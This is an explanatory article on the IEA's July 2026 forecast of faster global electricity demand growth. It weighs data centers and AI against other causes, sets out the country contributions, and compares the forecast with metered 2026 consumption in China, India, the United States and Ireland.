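# The IEA's July 2026 forecast of faster global electricity demand growth

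## What the IEA announced in July 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization in Paris that gathers energy statistics and publishes forecasts, released its *Electricity Mid-Year Update* on 23 July 2026. The agency forecast that world electricity demand, the total electricity used in a year, would grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, after growing 3% in 2025. Its press release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), puts consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, rising to 30,700 TWh in 2027.

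The agency expected this growth despite a war in the Middle East that had disrupted gas shipments and raised the cost of generating power in many regions. It named data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI models and most other online services, as one of the causes. Their electricity use is climbing steeply, but whether they are the main reason for the growth in global demand also depends on how much electricity they use compared with everything else.

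Some news coverage of the forecast focused on renewables rather than AI. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026), a wire story from the day of the release, led with the IEA's expectation that renewables would overtake coal in 2026 as the world's largest source of electricity. The story also reported the demand figures but did not mention data centers.

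"Accelerate" is relative to 2025, a fairly slow year, partly because an early monsoon reduced electricity use in India. In the previous summer's update, *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* (2025), the IEA put growth at 4.4% in 2024 and at an average of 2.6% a year from 2015 to 2023. The July 2026 forecast is for two years of growth well above that average but below the 2024 rate.

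### The agency and its electricity reports

According to GetMarks' *IEA Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026*, a study guide for exam candidates, governments set up the IEA within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency originally focused on oil, but its work now also covers gas, coal, renewables, electricity markets and energy efficiency. The IEA lists its 32 member countries in the front matter of *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a special report from April 2026. They include the United States, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Türkiye and most of the larger European economies, and the European Commission also takes part in the agency's work. China and India are not members but "association countries", which have looser ties to the agency, so the IEA's world forecasts cover some very large electricity users outside its membership.

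The IEA publishes two documents on electricity each year, and the July document is the second. The first, *Electricity 2026* (2026), came out in February. It covers electricity systems and markets, with forecasts of demand, supply and carbon dioxide emissions for the five years to 2030. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the February report forecast that demand would grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, or roughly 1,100 TWh each year. In the press release for that report, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), the IEA expected electricity demand to grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand.

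The July update does not forecast as far ahead as the February report. On its web page, *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), the IEA says the update builds on that earlier report, with updated data for 2025 and new forecasts for 2026 and 2027. More than half of 2026 had passed by 23 July, so the forecasters could use any available records from those months for the 2026 growth figure, but they had no records for 2027.

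A third IEA publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, is often confused with these two. It appears each autumn, looks decades ahead, and contains scenarios, whereas the electricity reports contain forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen to energy use if governments took particular actions. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes the three main scenarios in the 2026 edition. One counts only policies already in law or in force. Another, the Stated Policies Scenario, adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The last works backward from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for data centers in 2030, which comes from the Stated Policies Scenario and does not extend the July forecast.

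### Units, levels and growth

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour is what a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Terawatt-hours measure an amount of electricity, usually the amount a country or the world uses in a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures how much power something draws at a given moment. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, and dividing that by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 3,300 GW.

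The IEA's forecast is in terawatt-hours, but reports on data centers usually give gigawatts, because developers and grid operators plan around the power a site can draw. Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about how much power the site draws on average. On its topic page *Artificial intelligence*, the IEA says a 100-megawatt (0.1-gigawatt) AI data center uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. That comparison works if the site draws its full 100 megawatts every hour of the year, for a total of 0.876 TWh, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours per household. At half power on average, the site would use half as much.

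The IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, with the second rate applying to the larger 2026 total. Together, they give a rise of 7.54% over the two years (1.036 × 1.038 = 1.0754), or about 2,156 TWh on the 2025 total of 28,600 TWh. The IEA's own totals for 2025 and 2027 differ by 2,100 TWh. The gap is due to rounding, because the agency gives its totals to the nearest hundred TWh and its growth rates to one decimal place.

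| Year | Growth | World consumption | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0% | 28,600 TWh | about 830 TWh |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.6% | about 29,600 TWh | about 1,030 TWh |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.8% | 30,700 TWh | about 1,100 TWh |

The growth rates and the totals for 2025 and 2027 are the IEA's. The rest follows from them by arithmetic.

The forecast implies that the world's annual electricity consumption will grow by about 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. That is more than twice Japan's current annual use, which the IEA puts at slightly less than 950 TWh. The increase is equivalent to a constant draw of about 240 GW.

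The last concept, contribution to growth, is the part of a total's increase that comes from one country or one use. Most of the argument about AI depends on it, because a use that grows very fast can contribute little if it starts small. In the executive summary of its April report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That is an increase of about 70 TWh, in a year when world demand rose by about 830 TWh. On these estimates, data centers' demand grew nearly six times as fast as total demand but accounted for only about a twelfth of the increase, or a quarter of a percentage point of the 3% total growth. Both descriptions are correct, but readers will get quite different impressions depending on which one a headline uses.

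### Data centers and AI-focused data centers

A data center houses servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers handled email, payments, video and company records long before chatbots, and still do. The IEA says conventional ones draw 10 to 25 megawatts, while large AI sites can exceed 100 megawatts. It estimates that the largest one under construction will use as much electricity as 2 million households, or about 2 gigawatts at an average of 1 kilowatt per household.

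An AI-focused data center is one designed mainly for the specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. These chips sit close together and use a great deal of power. The IEA calculates that by 2027 one advanced server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have a peak demand equal to that of 65 households. The servers' power draw can also repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated power within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth the load.

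The IEA estimates that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole. The AI-focused category is based on what owners designed the buildings for, and conventional data centers can run some AI work too, so it does not exactly measure the electricity that AI uses. Some of the growth in data center consumption also comes from work other than AI.

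### The causes the IEA names

In the update's executive summary, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA attributes the growth to what it calls structural drivers, meaning causes that persist from year to year. It names these:

- growth in industry
- rising ownership of appliances
- faster uptake of electric vehicles
- faster uptake of air conditioning
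- faster uptake of heat pumps, which warm a building by moving heat into it from outside
- expanding data center capacity

The list gives no amounts, and nothing in it suggests a ranking. Data centers come last here and in the press release, which omits heat pumps, but they come before "electrification" on the update's web page, so the order is weak evidence of how much each item contributes. The executive summary puts data centers first only in a sentence about the United States, where the IEA describes growth as "led by" data centers, air conditioning and industry.

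Several of the items involve electricity replacing another fuel. An electric car replaces one that burned gasoline, and a heat pump often replaces a gas boiler, so electricity demand can rise even if people drive no farther and keep their homes no warmer. Data centers are different because most of their electricity goes to computing that wasn't previously done with another fuel.

The IEA warned that continued fighting in the Middle East and wider political tensions could slow the world economy and pull electricity demand below its forecast. A stronger-than-expected El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world, could push demand above the forecast by raising the need for cooling.

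### The phrase "unprecedented surge"

Some accounts of the July figures also attribute to the IEA the stronger claim that AI is driving an "unprecedented surge" in electricity demand from data centers. Neither the press release nor the executive summary contains that phrase or mentions artificial intelligence. Both refer only to data centers, as one item among several, and the executive summary uses "surging" to describe natural gas prices.

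The IEA uses both words elsewhere, and its use of "surge" comes close to the statement. Its topic page on AI says that AI "has been driving a surge in electricity demand from data centres", and its April 2026 press release is titled *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These sources support attributing to the IEA the view that AI is behind a surge in data center demand.

The IEA, however, applies "unprecedented" to other things. In the April executive summary, it says the energy efficiency of AI is improving for each task "at a rate unprecedented in energy history". If anything, that finding counts against the statement, because better efficiency lowers the electricity needed for a given amount of AI work, although the agency adds that newer uses of AI can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of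 IEA slides from June, says the power needs of AI sites are pushing electrical technologies and supply chains to evolve "at unprecedented speeds". This passage is about data centers, but it describes how quickly equipment is changing. In November, the agency used the word in a headline about the energy crisis, *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026).

Someone probably combined the two words while paraphrasing, but this is a guess, and the agency publishes so much that the exact phrase may appear somewhere in its publications. Unless someone finds a page that contains it, the quotation marks should be removed.

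The difference matters because "unprecedented" is a historical claim, and supporting it would require comparing data center growth in 2025 with growth in earlier periods. The IEA's April press release instead compares 17% growth for data centers with 3% growth for world electricity demand in the same year. The agency also reported that the 17% was in line with its earlier projections. When it examined how investors valued energy companies, it found no sign that AI's electricity demand had generally raised those valuations, and called that demand "simply too small in the context of the energy sector as a whole".

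## The forecast by country and cause

The world growth rate is an average of national rates, weighted by electricity use. China uses about a third of the world's electricity, so a small change there can matter more than a large one in India. For 2026 the IEA forecasts growth of 5.5% in China, 7% in India and about 2% in both the United States and the European Union. On these figures, about half of the acceleration in global growth from 3% to 3.6% comes from India recovering after a weak year. The United States, where data centers account for around half of the growth in demand, doesn't add to the acceleration until 2027.

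### How forecasters look a year or two ahead

Most of the buildings, factories and appliances that will use electricity next year already exist. Forecasters therefore start from the latest full year of consumption, then estimate how much use of existing equipment will change and how much new equipment will come into use.

Economic growth is usually the starting assumption, because factories, shops and offices use more electricity when business is good. The IEA's February report took its assumptions about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, from the International Monetary Fund's January 2026 outlook. Changes in the Fund's outlook affect the electricity forecast. The IEA cut its forecast for EU demand growth in 2025 from 1.6% to 1.1% in its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025*, and gave the Fund's lower GDP forecast as one reason.

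GDP alone is becoming a worse guide to electricity demand. In the demand chapter of the February report, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA says electricity use normally tracks the economy closely. For three decades, it grew much faster than GDP only around recessions and other shocks, but in 2024 it did so in an ordinary year. The pattern reversed slightly in 2025, partly because of the weather, but the agency expects electricity use to grow faster than GDP through 2030. If it does, forecasts based on the old ratio would be too low.

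The missing growth has to come from trends in particular sectors, which forecasters can estimate by counting equipment. China added more than 5 million electric vehicles in the first half of 2025. If each used 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year (a round number for illustration), they would add 12.5 TWh to annual demand, regardless of GDP. The IEA also tracks sales of appliances and heat pumps, output of steel and aluminum, and surveys of factory managers about orders and employment.

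Weather can outweigh all of this in a single year. Forecasters measure hot weather in cooling degree days, the total number of degrees by which daily average temperatures exceed a threshold over a season. Heating degree days are the equivalent for cold weather. Nobody can forecast next summer's temperatures accurately, so forecasters often assume average weather. A heatwave or a wet summer then causes a forecasting error.

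Monthly records help forecasters with the current year. Forecasters can also use them to see when a weak period a year earlier will make growth look higher. In mid-2025, for example, the IEA expected Chinese growth to pick up later that year, partly because the second half of 2024 had been weaker than the first.

Large construction projects give some advance notice of the following year's electricity demand. The IEA's 2025 update cites plans by Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft to spend $320 billion that year, up from $230 billion in 2024. It also says that US spending on factory construction had doubled since early 2022. To convert this spending into terawatt-hours, forecasters still have to estimate when each building will open and how heavily its owner will use it.

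### What the IEA discloses

The IEA explains its forecasts mostly in words. Its demand chapters list the indicators above, which show what the forecasters looked at, but contain no equations and don't give each indicator's weight. The agency occasionally states an assumption outright. In the February executive summary, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the EU forecast depends on "a moderate rebound in industrial activity". The agency describes its forecast of 6.4% a year for India as in line with the Fund's GDP forecasts.

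The July executive summary and press release don't give the GDP growth assumed for each country, the assumed gas price, or the date by which shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, are assumed to return to normal. These assumptions matter more than usual this year. The GDP outlook in the February report predates the disruption in the strait, and the July summary doesn't show how much the forecasters lowered it.

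Unlike the July list, the February chapter gives figures for some of the causes of growth, though only for 2025 to 2030 as a whole. Buildings account for 49% of the expected growth in world demand. Cooling, data centers and heat pumps together make up almost half of that, or a little under a quarter of the total. Transport accounts for more than 10% of the total, twice its share over the previous five years, and industry for much of the rest.

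Without the underlying assumptions, outsiders can test the forecast only by comparing it with actual demand. If it proves wrong, they will have trouble telling whether the forecasters misjudged the economy, the weather or the way people use electricity.

### The largest economies

The IEA expects growth in China's electricity demand to rise from 5.2% in 2025 to 5.5% in 2026, which it attributes to manufacturing and electric vehicle charging. CarbonCopy's *IEA: India's Electricity Demand to Grow 7%* (2026), a news report on the July update, also lists digital services and air conditioning. The faster growth depends heavily on factories. The IEA's review of 2025, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, reports that Chinese industrial demand grew by only 3.7% that year, after 6.0% in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, because trade barriers, economic uncertainty and weak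 domestic consumption held it back. Industry accounted for half of China's demand growth over the past five years, so even a modest recovery could raise the national rate by the forecast 0.3 percentage points.

China's electricity use grew 5.3% in the first half of 2026, close to the forecast of 5.5% for the year, according to Yicai Global's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026). Electricity use in services grew 8%, the fastest of the three main sectors of the economy, according to an article on the website of the People's Government of Hunan Province (2026). To reach 5.5% for the year, China would need growth of about 5.7% in the second half, but growth in July was only 1.7%, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026).

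India's electricity demand growth is forecast to rise the most, from 1.6% in 2025 to 7% in 2026. Demand grew by 5.8% in the first four months of 2025, but the monsoon arrived early in May. Cooler weather reduced the use of air conditioning, and heavier rain meant that farmers pumped less water. Hot weather normally accounts for around 15% of India's electricity demand in June, but in June 2025 cooling degree days were 12% lower than a year before.

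The monsoon probably doesn't fully explain India's weak demand growth in 2025. Demand grew by 1.4% in the first half of the year, and the IEA's first estimate for the full year was also 1.4%, so growth in the second half must have been about as weak. An early start to the rains can't explain that on its own. The IEA also describes the monsoon as unusually intense, which may have prolonged the effect, but in mid-2025 the agency was blaming weak industrial activity as well. Normal rainfall alone therefore might not restore all the missing growth. CarbonCopy reports that industry and severe heatwaves both pushed Indian demand to record highs in 2026, so two of the likely causes of the slump had reversed.

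The 7% growth forecast for India in 2026 would partly be a recovery from 2025, when demand grew by only 1.6%. Growth over the two years would average 4.3% a year, compared with more than 6% in each of the four years before 2025, so consumption in 2026 would still be below the earlier trend.

For the United States, the July executive summary forecasts growth of "close to 2%" in 2026, with data centers first among the causes. CarbonCopy gives a more exact 1.8%. That is slightly slower than the 2% the IEA reports for 2025, when a cold winter increased heating and data centers accounted for around half of the growth. The agency still calls the trend strong, and it is by American standards, since the 2025 rate was more than three times the average of the previous decade.

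In the European Union, growth rises from 1% to about 2%, or 2.1% in CarbonCopy's account. The IEA attributes this to continued electrification, a colder start to the year and cooling during heatwaves. Some of the increase therefore comes from weather that may not recur in 2027, and some is recovery from the last energy crisis, when EU industry cut its electricity use by about 6% in 2022 and again in 2023. The IEA doesn't expect the EU's total demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

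### The cuts in Pakistan and Bangladesh

The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. Prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the 2022–23 energy crisis. Richer importers paid more or burned coal instead. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG and are far more sensitive to its price, adopted fuel-saving measures that reduced electricity consumption.

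Daily Observer's *ME conflict hits BD's power sector* (2026), a report from Dhaka on the IEA's findings, says the agency expects Bangladesh's demand to remain under pressure for the rest of the year. Neither that report nor the IEA's summary gives the size of the cuts. They are serious for the people affected but have little effect on the world total. If a country that used 150 TWh a year cut its consumption by 10%, growth in world demand would fall by about 0.05 percentage points.

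"Demand" is slightly misleading here, because when a government restricts supply, people may use less electricity while wanting as much as before. Lower consumption in Pakistan and Bangladesh is a sign of expensive fuel, and possibly of shortages, rather than of people wanting less electricity.

### How much each country adds to world growth

A country's contribution to world growth is its share of world consumption in the previous year multiplied by its own growth rate. In the February report, the IEA puts 2025 consumption at a little over 9,500 TWh in China and 28,200 TWh worldwide, which gives China a share of 33.7%. China's forecast growth of 5.5% in 2026 therefore contributes 1.85 percentage points, or just over half of the world's 3.6%.

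The same chapter puts EU consumption at roughly 2,600 TWh. Starting levels for India and the United States can be calculated from the IEA's five-year forecasts. The agency expects India's consumption to grow by 6.4% a year, adding a little over 570 TWh by 2030. Five years at that rate is a 36% increase, so India started from about 1,570 TWh. The same method gives 4,000 to 4,300 TWh for the United States, depending on the exact rate behind the forecast of "close to 2%" annual growth. The calculation below assumes 4,200 TWh.

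| | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Contribution in 2025 | Contribution in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 1.72 | 1.85 | +0.14 |
| India | 1,570 | 1.6% | 7.0% | 0.09 | 0.39 | +0.30 |
| United States | 4,200 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| European Union | 2,600 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.09 | 0.19 | +0.10 |
| Rest of the world | 10,330 | about 2.2% | about 2.4% | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
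| World | 28,200 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |

Contributions are in percentage points, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The growth rates for the rest of the world are what is left after subtracting the four large economies. The world total comes from the February edition because the country levels do too. Using the IEA's July total of 28,600 TWh would make each country's contribution 1% to 2% smaller. As a check, the method gives China 57% of world growth in 2025, compared with the IEA's figure of 58%.

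China accounts for the largest share of the forecast growth. Its consumption would rise by about 520 TWh in 2026, more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centers used in 2025. But China's consumption grew by nearly as much in 2025, so it explains less than a quarter of the acceleration in global demand.

India accounts for about half of the forecast rise in global growth from 3% to 3.6%, or 0.30 of the 0.6 percentage points. The published rates are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from two-fifths to two-thirds. If India's demand had grown by 6% in 2025, roughly in line with earlier years, world growth that year would have been about 3.25% instead of 3%, and the rise to 3.6% would have been much smaller.

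The United States contributes slightly less to global growth in 2026 than in 2025. Data centers are an important cause of US growth in both years, but they could explain the global acceleration only if they added considerably more electricity demand in 2026 than in 2025. If they do so in the United States, other uses must be offsetting the increase.

The same calculation works for uses within a country. According to SMM's *China's charging services power consumption jumps 56.9%* (2026), vehicle charging and internet data services together contributed 0.9 percentage points to China's electricity demand growth in the first half of 2026. Charging rose to 81.0 TWh, and data services rose 44% to 49.4 TWh. From those figures, charging contributed about 0.6 points and data services about 0.3 of the 5.3% total growth.

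### The step up in 2027

The text of the IEA's summary gives only worldwide figures for 2027. CarbonCopy reports one national figure, 3% growth in the United States, which it attributes to data centers, industrial activity and cooling.

That is a large jump from 1.8%. It would raise the US contribution to world growth by 0.17 percentage points, from 0.27 to about 0.44, while world growth rises by 0.2 points. On these numbers, the United States accounts for most of the further acceleration in 2027, and the combined contribution of all other countries barely changes. The US share is uncertain here too, because rounding means the 0.2 could be anything between 0.1 and 0.3.

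The case that data centers are speeding up growth in world electricity demand is stronger for 2027 than for 2026, although American factories and air conditioners also contribute. But there is no consumption data for 2027 yet. In February, the IEA expected US demand to grow by an average of nearly 2% a year through 2030, or about 84 TWh annually. Growth of 3% in 2027 would add almost 130 TWh. Either the agency has raised its expectations for US demand or it expects unusually large growth in 2027.

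The February report forecast that electricity demand would grow by an average of 4.9% a year in China, 6.4% in India and 2.3% in the EU from 2026 to 2030. These figures are a rough guide to what the IEA may now expect, but they aren't forecasts for 2027 because they are five-year averages and predate the energy shock.

### Risks in both directions

The contribution formula gives a rough estimate of how much electricity demand growth might slow if the war in the Middle East weakens the world economy. Each percentage point off China's demand growth takes about 0.34 points off the world's, compared with 0.15 for the United States, 0.09 for the EU and 0.06 for India. If China's demand grew by 4.5% instead of 5.5%, world growth would fall to about 3.3%, eliminating more than half of the expected acceleration. India's growth would have to fall about six points short of its forecast to have the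 same effect.

A strong El Niño could push electricity demand above the forecast, especially in India, where El Niño years often bring a weaker monsoon. In 2025, India's monsoon was stronger instead.

The IEA says El Niño also typically reduces hydropower and wind generation, especially in Latin America and Southeast Asia, leaving countries more reliant on coal and gas to prevent shortfalls. Because LNG is expensive this year, some of them may struggle to buy enough. Consumption could then fall short of what people want to use, as it has in Pakistan and Bangladesh. The agency presents El Niño as a reason for higher demand. That seems right globally, but in a country that depends on dams and imported gas, El Niño could raise or lower measured consumption.

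### What a single number can tell a reader

The IEA's summary forecasts growth of 3.6%, a single best estimate with no range. The agency doesn't say how likely growth is to fall within, say, half a percentage point of that figure. It says whether the risks it names would raise or lower growth, but not by how much or how likely they are. The forecast shows that the IEA expects faster growth than in 2025, and why, but the decimal place doesn't indicate how accurate the figure is.

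The China Electricity Council, an industry body, instead gives ranges. It expects demand to grow 5% to 6% in the second half of the year, with a peak load of 1,570 to 1,630 gigawatts, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). The growth range has no stated probability, so it doesn't fully measure the uncertainty either, but it makes clear that 5.5% isn't exact. A one-point difference in China's second-half growth would change annual world growth by about 0.17 points, nearly as much as the increase from 3.6% to 3.8% that the IEA forecasts for 2027.

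The IEA gives no range for its forecast, but its past revisions give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Between February and July 2025, it lowered its forecast of demand growth for that year from 4% to 3.3%, a bigger change than the 0.6-point acceleration it now expects. It also raised its estimate of world consumption in 2025 from 28,200 TWh in February 2026 to 28,600 TWh in July. That 400 TWh increase is more than a third of the growth it expects in 2026, but it hardly affects the comparison between years because estimated growth for 2025 stayed at 3%.

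## Metered electricity use in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, meters had recorded most of the year's electricity use. China had published figures for ten months, the United States for at least eight, and India through November. Chinese demand had grown much more slowly than the IEA forecast in July, Indian demand much faster, and American demand at about the forecast rate. These records are less useful for judging AI's part in the growth, because very few countries count data centers separately.

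### How countries count electricity

Statisticians can count electricity when power plants generate it, while it flows through the grid, or when customers pay for it. Generation exceeds sales because plants use some of their own output and power lines lose some as heat. Countries that trade electricity also have to add imports and subtract exports. Some official figures leave out small producers. The output data in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production from January to February 2026* (2026), for example, cover only Chinese industrial companies above a set size.

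Grid figures are available soonest because operators have to match supply and demand at every moment. India's total for November was available by 1 December. It was 136.54 TWh, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India's power consumption rises 11% to 136.54 billion units in November* (2026). Grid-India, the national grid operator, put generation for the same month at 149.21 TWh, up 11.1%, according to Business Standard's *Coal-fired power generation rises for eighth month in November* (2026). The totals differ by almost 13 TWh, but the growth rates nearly match, so growth rates are safer than levels for comparing sources.

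Figures compiled from bills take longer to appear. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, released its August data on 23 October in *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The agency surveys about 450 utilities and other sellers and about 1,900 power plants monthly, then estimates the rest statistically. Final figures take much longer, and the EIA dates its final sales data for 2024 to October 2025. Billing periods also don't match calendar months, because they last 28 to 35 days and can start mid-month. This may partly explain why US generation rose 6.8% in August while sales rose only 4.6%.

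Most of these systems give reliable totals but provide little detail on who used the electricity. The US survey classifies customers as residential, commercial, industrial or transportation. According to the notes in the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), some utilities sort businesses by industry code and others by how much power they use. One utility might therefore count a data center as commercial and another as industrial. The EIA also warns that utilities sometimes reclassify customers, which can look like growth in one group and decline in another.

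### Where the growth came from in 2025

The IEA combines national records with its own estimates to get a world total. Its *Global Energy Review* of April 2026 attributed nearly 45% of 2025's growth in electricity use to buildings, or roughly 360 of about 800 TWh. Industry contributed the next largest share. Transport accounted for more than 10% of the growth, or at least 80 TWh, compared with an average of 4% over the previous decade.

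The IEA counts data centers as part of the buildings sector. Their electricity use grew by an estimated 70 TWh, which was about a fifth of the growth in buildings and slightly less than the growth in transport. Most of the remaining growth in buildings came from appliances, air conditioners, heat pumps and ordinary commercial premises. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* describes the shares of electric vehicles and data centers as "relatively slim" and says industry, household appliances and other commercial buildings accounted for most of the growth.

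This breakdown is less certain than the total. No national grid meters air conditioners separately, so the IEA has to estimate such uses from equipment sales, weather and surveys.

Advanced economies accounted for 20% of global growth in electricity use in 2025, up from around 5% over the previous decade. Data centers and the cold American winter both contributed. Growth in Southeast Asia fell from 8.6% in 2024 to about 3% in 2025, partly because of milder weather. Weather had a large effect there and in India, but worldwide, extra heating offset most of the drop in cooling. The IEA estimates that the net effect on electricity use in buildings was less than 10 TWh.

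The calendar may have mattered more, because 2024 was a leap year and 2025 was one day shorter. Total electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, which means that average daily use grew by about 3.3%. The IEA's forecast for 2026 compares two years of equal length. Nothing in the IEA's summaries suggests that it adjusts for the leap year, and if it doesn't, the missing day accounts for almost half of the rise in growth from 3% in 2025 to 3.6% in 2026.

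### How 2026 compares with the forecast

| | IEA forecast for 2026 | Official or grid data | Compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5% | 3.7% (January–October) | well below |
| India | 7% | 11.7% (April–October), 11% (November) | above |
| United States | close to 2% | about 2.0% (January–August) | about the same |

China used 8,944 TWh in the first ten months, 3.7% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). The 5.5% forecast is now almost certainly out of reach. China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, as reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). To finish 5.5% higher, the country would need growth of about 14% in November and December, after 1.6% in October. Even the China Electricity Council's July forecast of 5% to 6%, which Xinhua's *Power use surges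 in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) repeats, would need about 11%. (The official totals are higher than the IEA's, probably because they include more of the power sector's own use, but the two sources agreed closely on growth in 2025.)

The IEA's figure looked sensible when the agency published it. Growth was 6.1% in January and February, according to a headline listed by Mysteel, a commodities news service, and 5.3% in the first half. After that, growth fell, reaching 1.2% in September.

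Chinese officials attribute the slower growth in October 2026 to the comparison with a strong October 2025. China Daily's *China's power use up 10.4% in October* (2025) reports that consumption rose 10.4% that month, when unusual heat in eastern and central China kept air conditioners running. The National Energy Administration says growth averaged 6.1% a year from October 2024 to October 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Household Electricity Use Falls 6.4% in October* (2026) reports that household use fell 6.4% in October 2026, its fifth monthly decline in a row.

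That explanation is correct but accounts for only part of the shortfall. Households use only about 15% of China's electricity. If their use had grown by 6% over the ten months instead of falling by 0.8%, total growth would have been about 4.8%, still below the forecast. Heavy industry accounts for part of the rest. *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%* (Zhou, 2026) reports that electricity use in the four most energy-intensive industries fell 0.8% in October, and Xinhua reports that it was their third straight monthly decline.

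India, by contrast, will very probably beat the IEA's 7% forecast. The ratings agency ICRA puts growth from April to October at 11.7%, according to Business Standard's *India's power demand growth to average 8.5% in FY27, says ICRA report* (2026). The IEA's forecast covers the whole calendar year, but if all months are weighted equally, seven months at 11.7% and November at 11% would produce annual growth of about 7.7% even with no growth in January to March or December.

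Heat and weak demand the year before explain much of this. Prokerala's *India's power demand seen growing up to 7 pc in FY27* (2026) reports that demand in April and May fell 1.2% in 2025, then rose 7.6% in 2026. In June, a heatwave and a late monsoon pushed growth to 11.6%, according to The Pioneer's *Power consumption grows to 166.46 bn units in June* (2026). Growth was 10.9% in July, when rainfall was 15% below normal, according to ANI's *Hotter, Drier Weather to Boost India's Power Demand 6.5-7.5% This Fiscal* (2026). The November figure also compares a festival month with an ordinary one, because Diwali fell in October in 2025 and in November in 2026. If India finishes the year at 10%, its average growth over 2025 and 2026 will be 5.7%, close to the pace of earlier years.

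The strong El Niño that the IEA had warned about seems to have raised electricity demand in India by bringing heat and poor rains. An official at the China Electricity Council told Zhou that it brought cooler weather to eastern and central China in October and held consumption down.

In the United States, electricity sales from January to August 2026 totaled 2,810 TWh in the EIA's October release. The monthly figures for 2025 in the agency's August tables add up to 2,754 TWh for the same period, so growth was about 2.0%. The EIA has since revised some of the 2025 data, so the digit after the decimal point is uncertain. Growth was only 1.2% in the first half of the year, and a hot summer then raised it. The comparison with August 2025 also raised growth because that month was mild, with 9.1% fewer cooling degree days than August 2024, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

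The EIA expects growth for the year to be a little above the IEA's forecast. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports an EIA forecast of 2.2% growth in US consumption. The November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that power companies' generation will grow by 2.7% and attributes this to commercial demand and the hot summer.

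The IEA's July summary gives no running total for the European Union to compare with the 2% forecast, so it is unclear whether the EU is ahead or behind.

China's shortfall affects world growth far more than India's surplus because China uses about six times as much electricity. If full-year growth is 3.7% in China, 10% in India, and matches the IEA's forecast in every other country, world growth would be about 3.2%, not 3.6%. That is no faster than in 2025 after adjusting for the leap day. Data centers can't be the reason for such a shortfall, since electricity use in China's data services sector grew by more than 40% over the same ten months.

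### Ireland's data center meters

Ireland has the clearest national record of data center consumption, which its Central Statistics Office (CSO) compiles from meter readings. The latest release, *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026), reports that data centers used 7.66 TWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity in the country, compared with 18% for urban households.

| Year | Data center use (TWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of Irish total |
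|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | – | 5% |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 10% | 23% |

Data centers account for 77% of the growth in Irish electricity consumption since 2015. All other customers together used only 8% more in 2025 than in 2015, despite a growing population and economy. The 77% share and the growth rates before 2025 are calculated from the CSO's totals.

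Ireland is far too small for its data to be strong evidence of global trends. Its data centers use about 1.6% of the electricity that the IEA estimates data centers use worldwide, and the 0.69 TWh they added in 2025 is about 1% of the estimated global increase. Their 10% growth is also well below the IEA's global figure of 17%. Limits on new grid connections around Dublin probably explain part of the difference.

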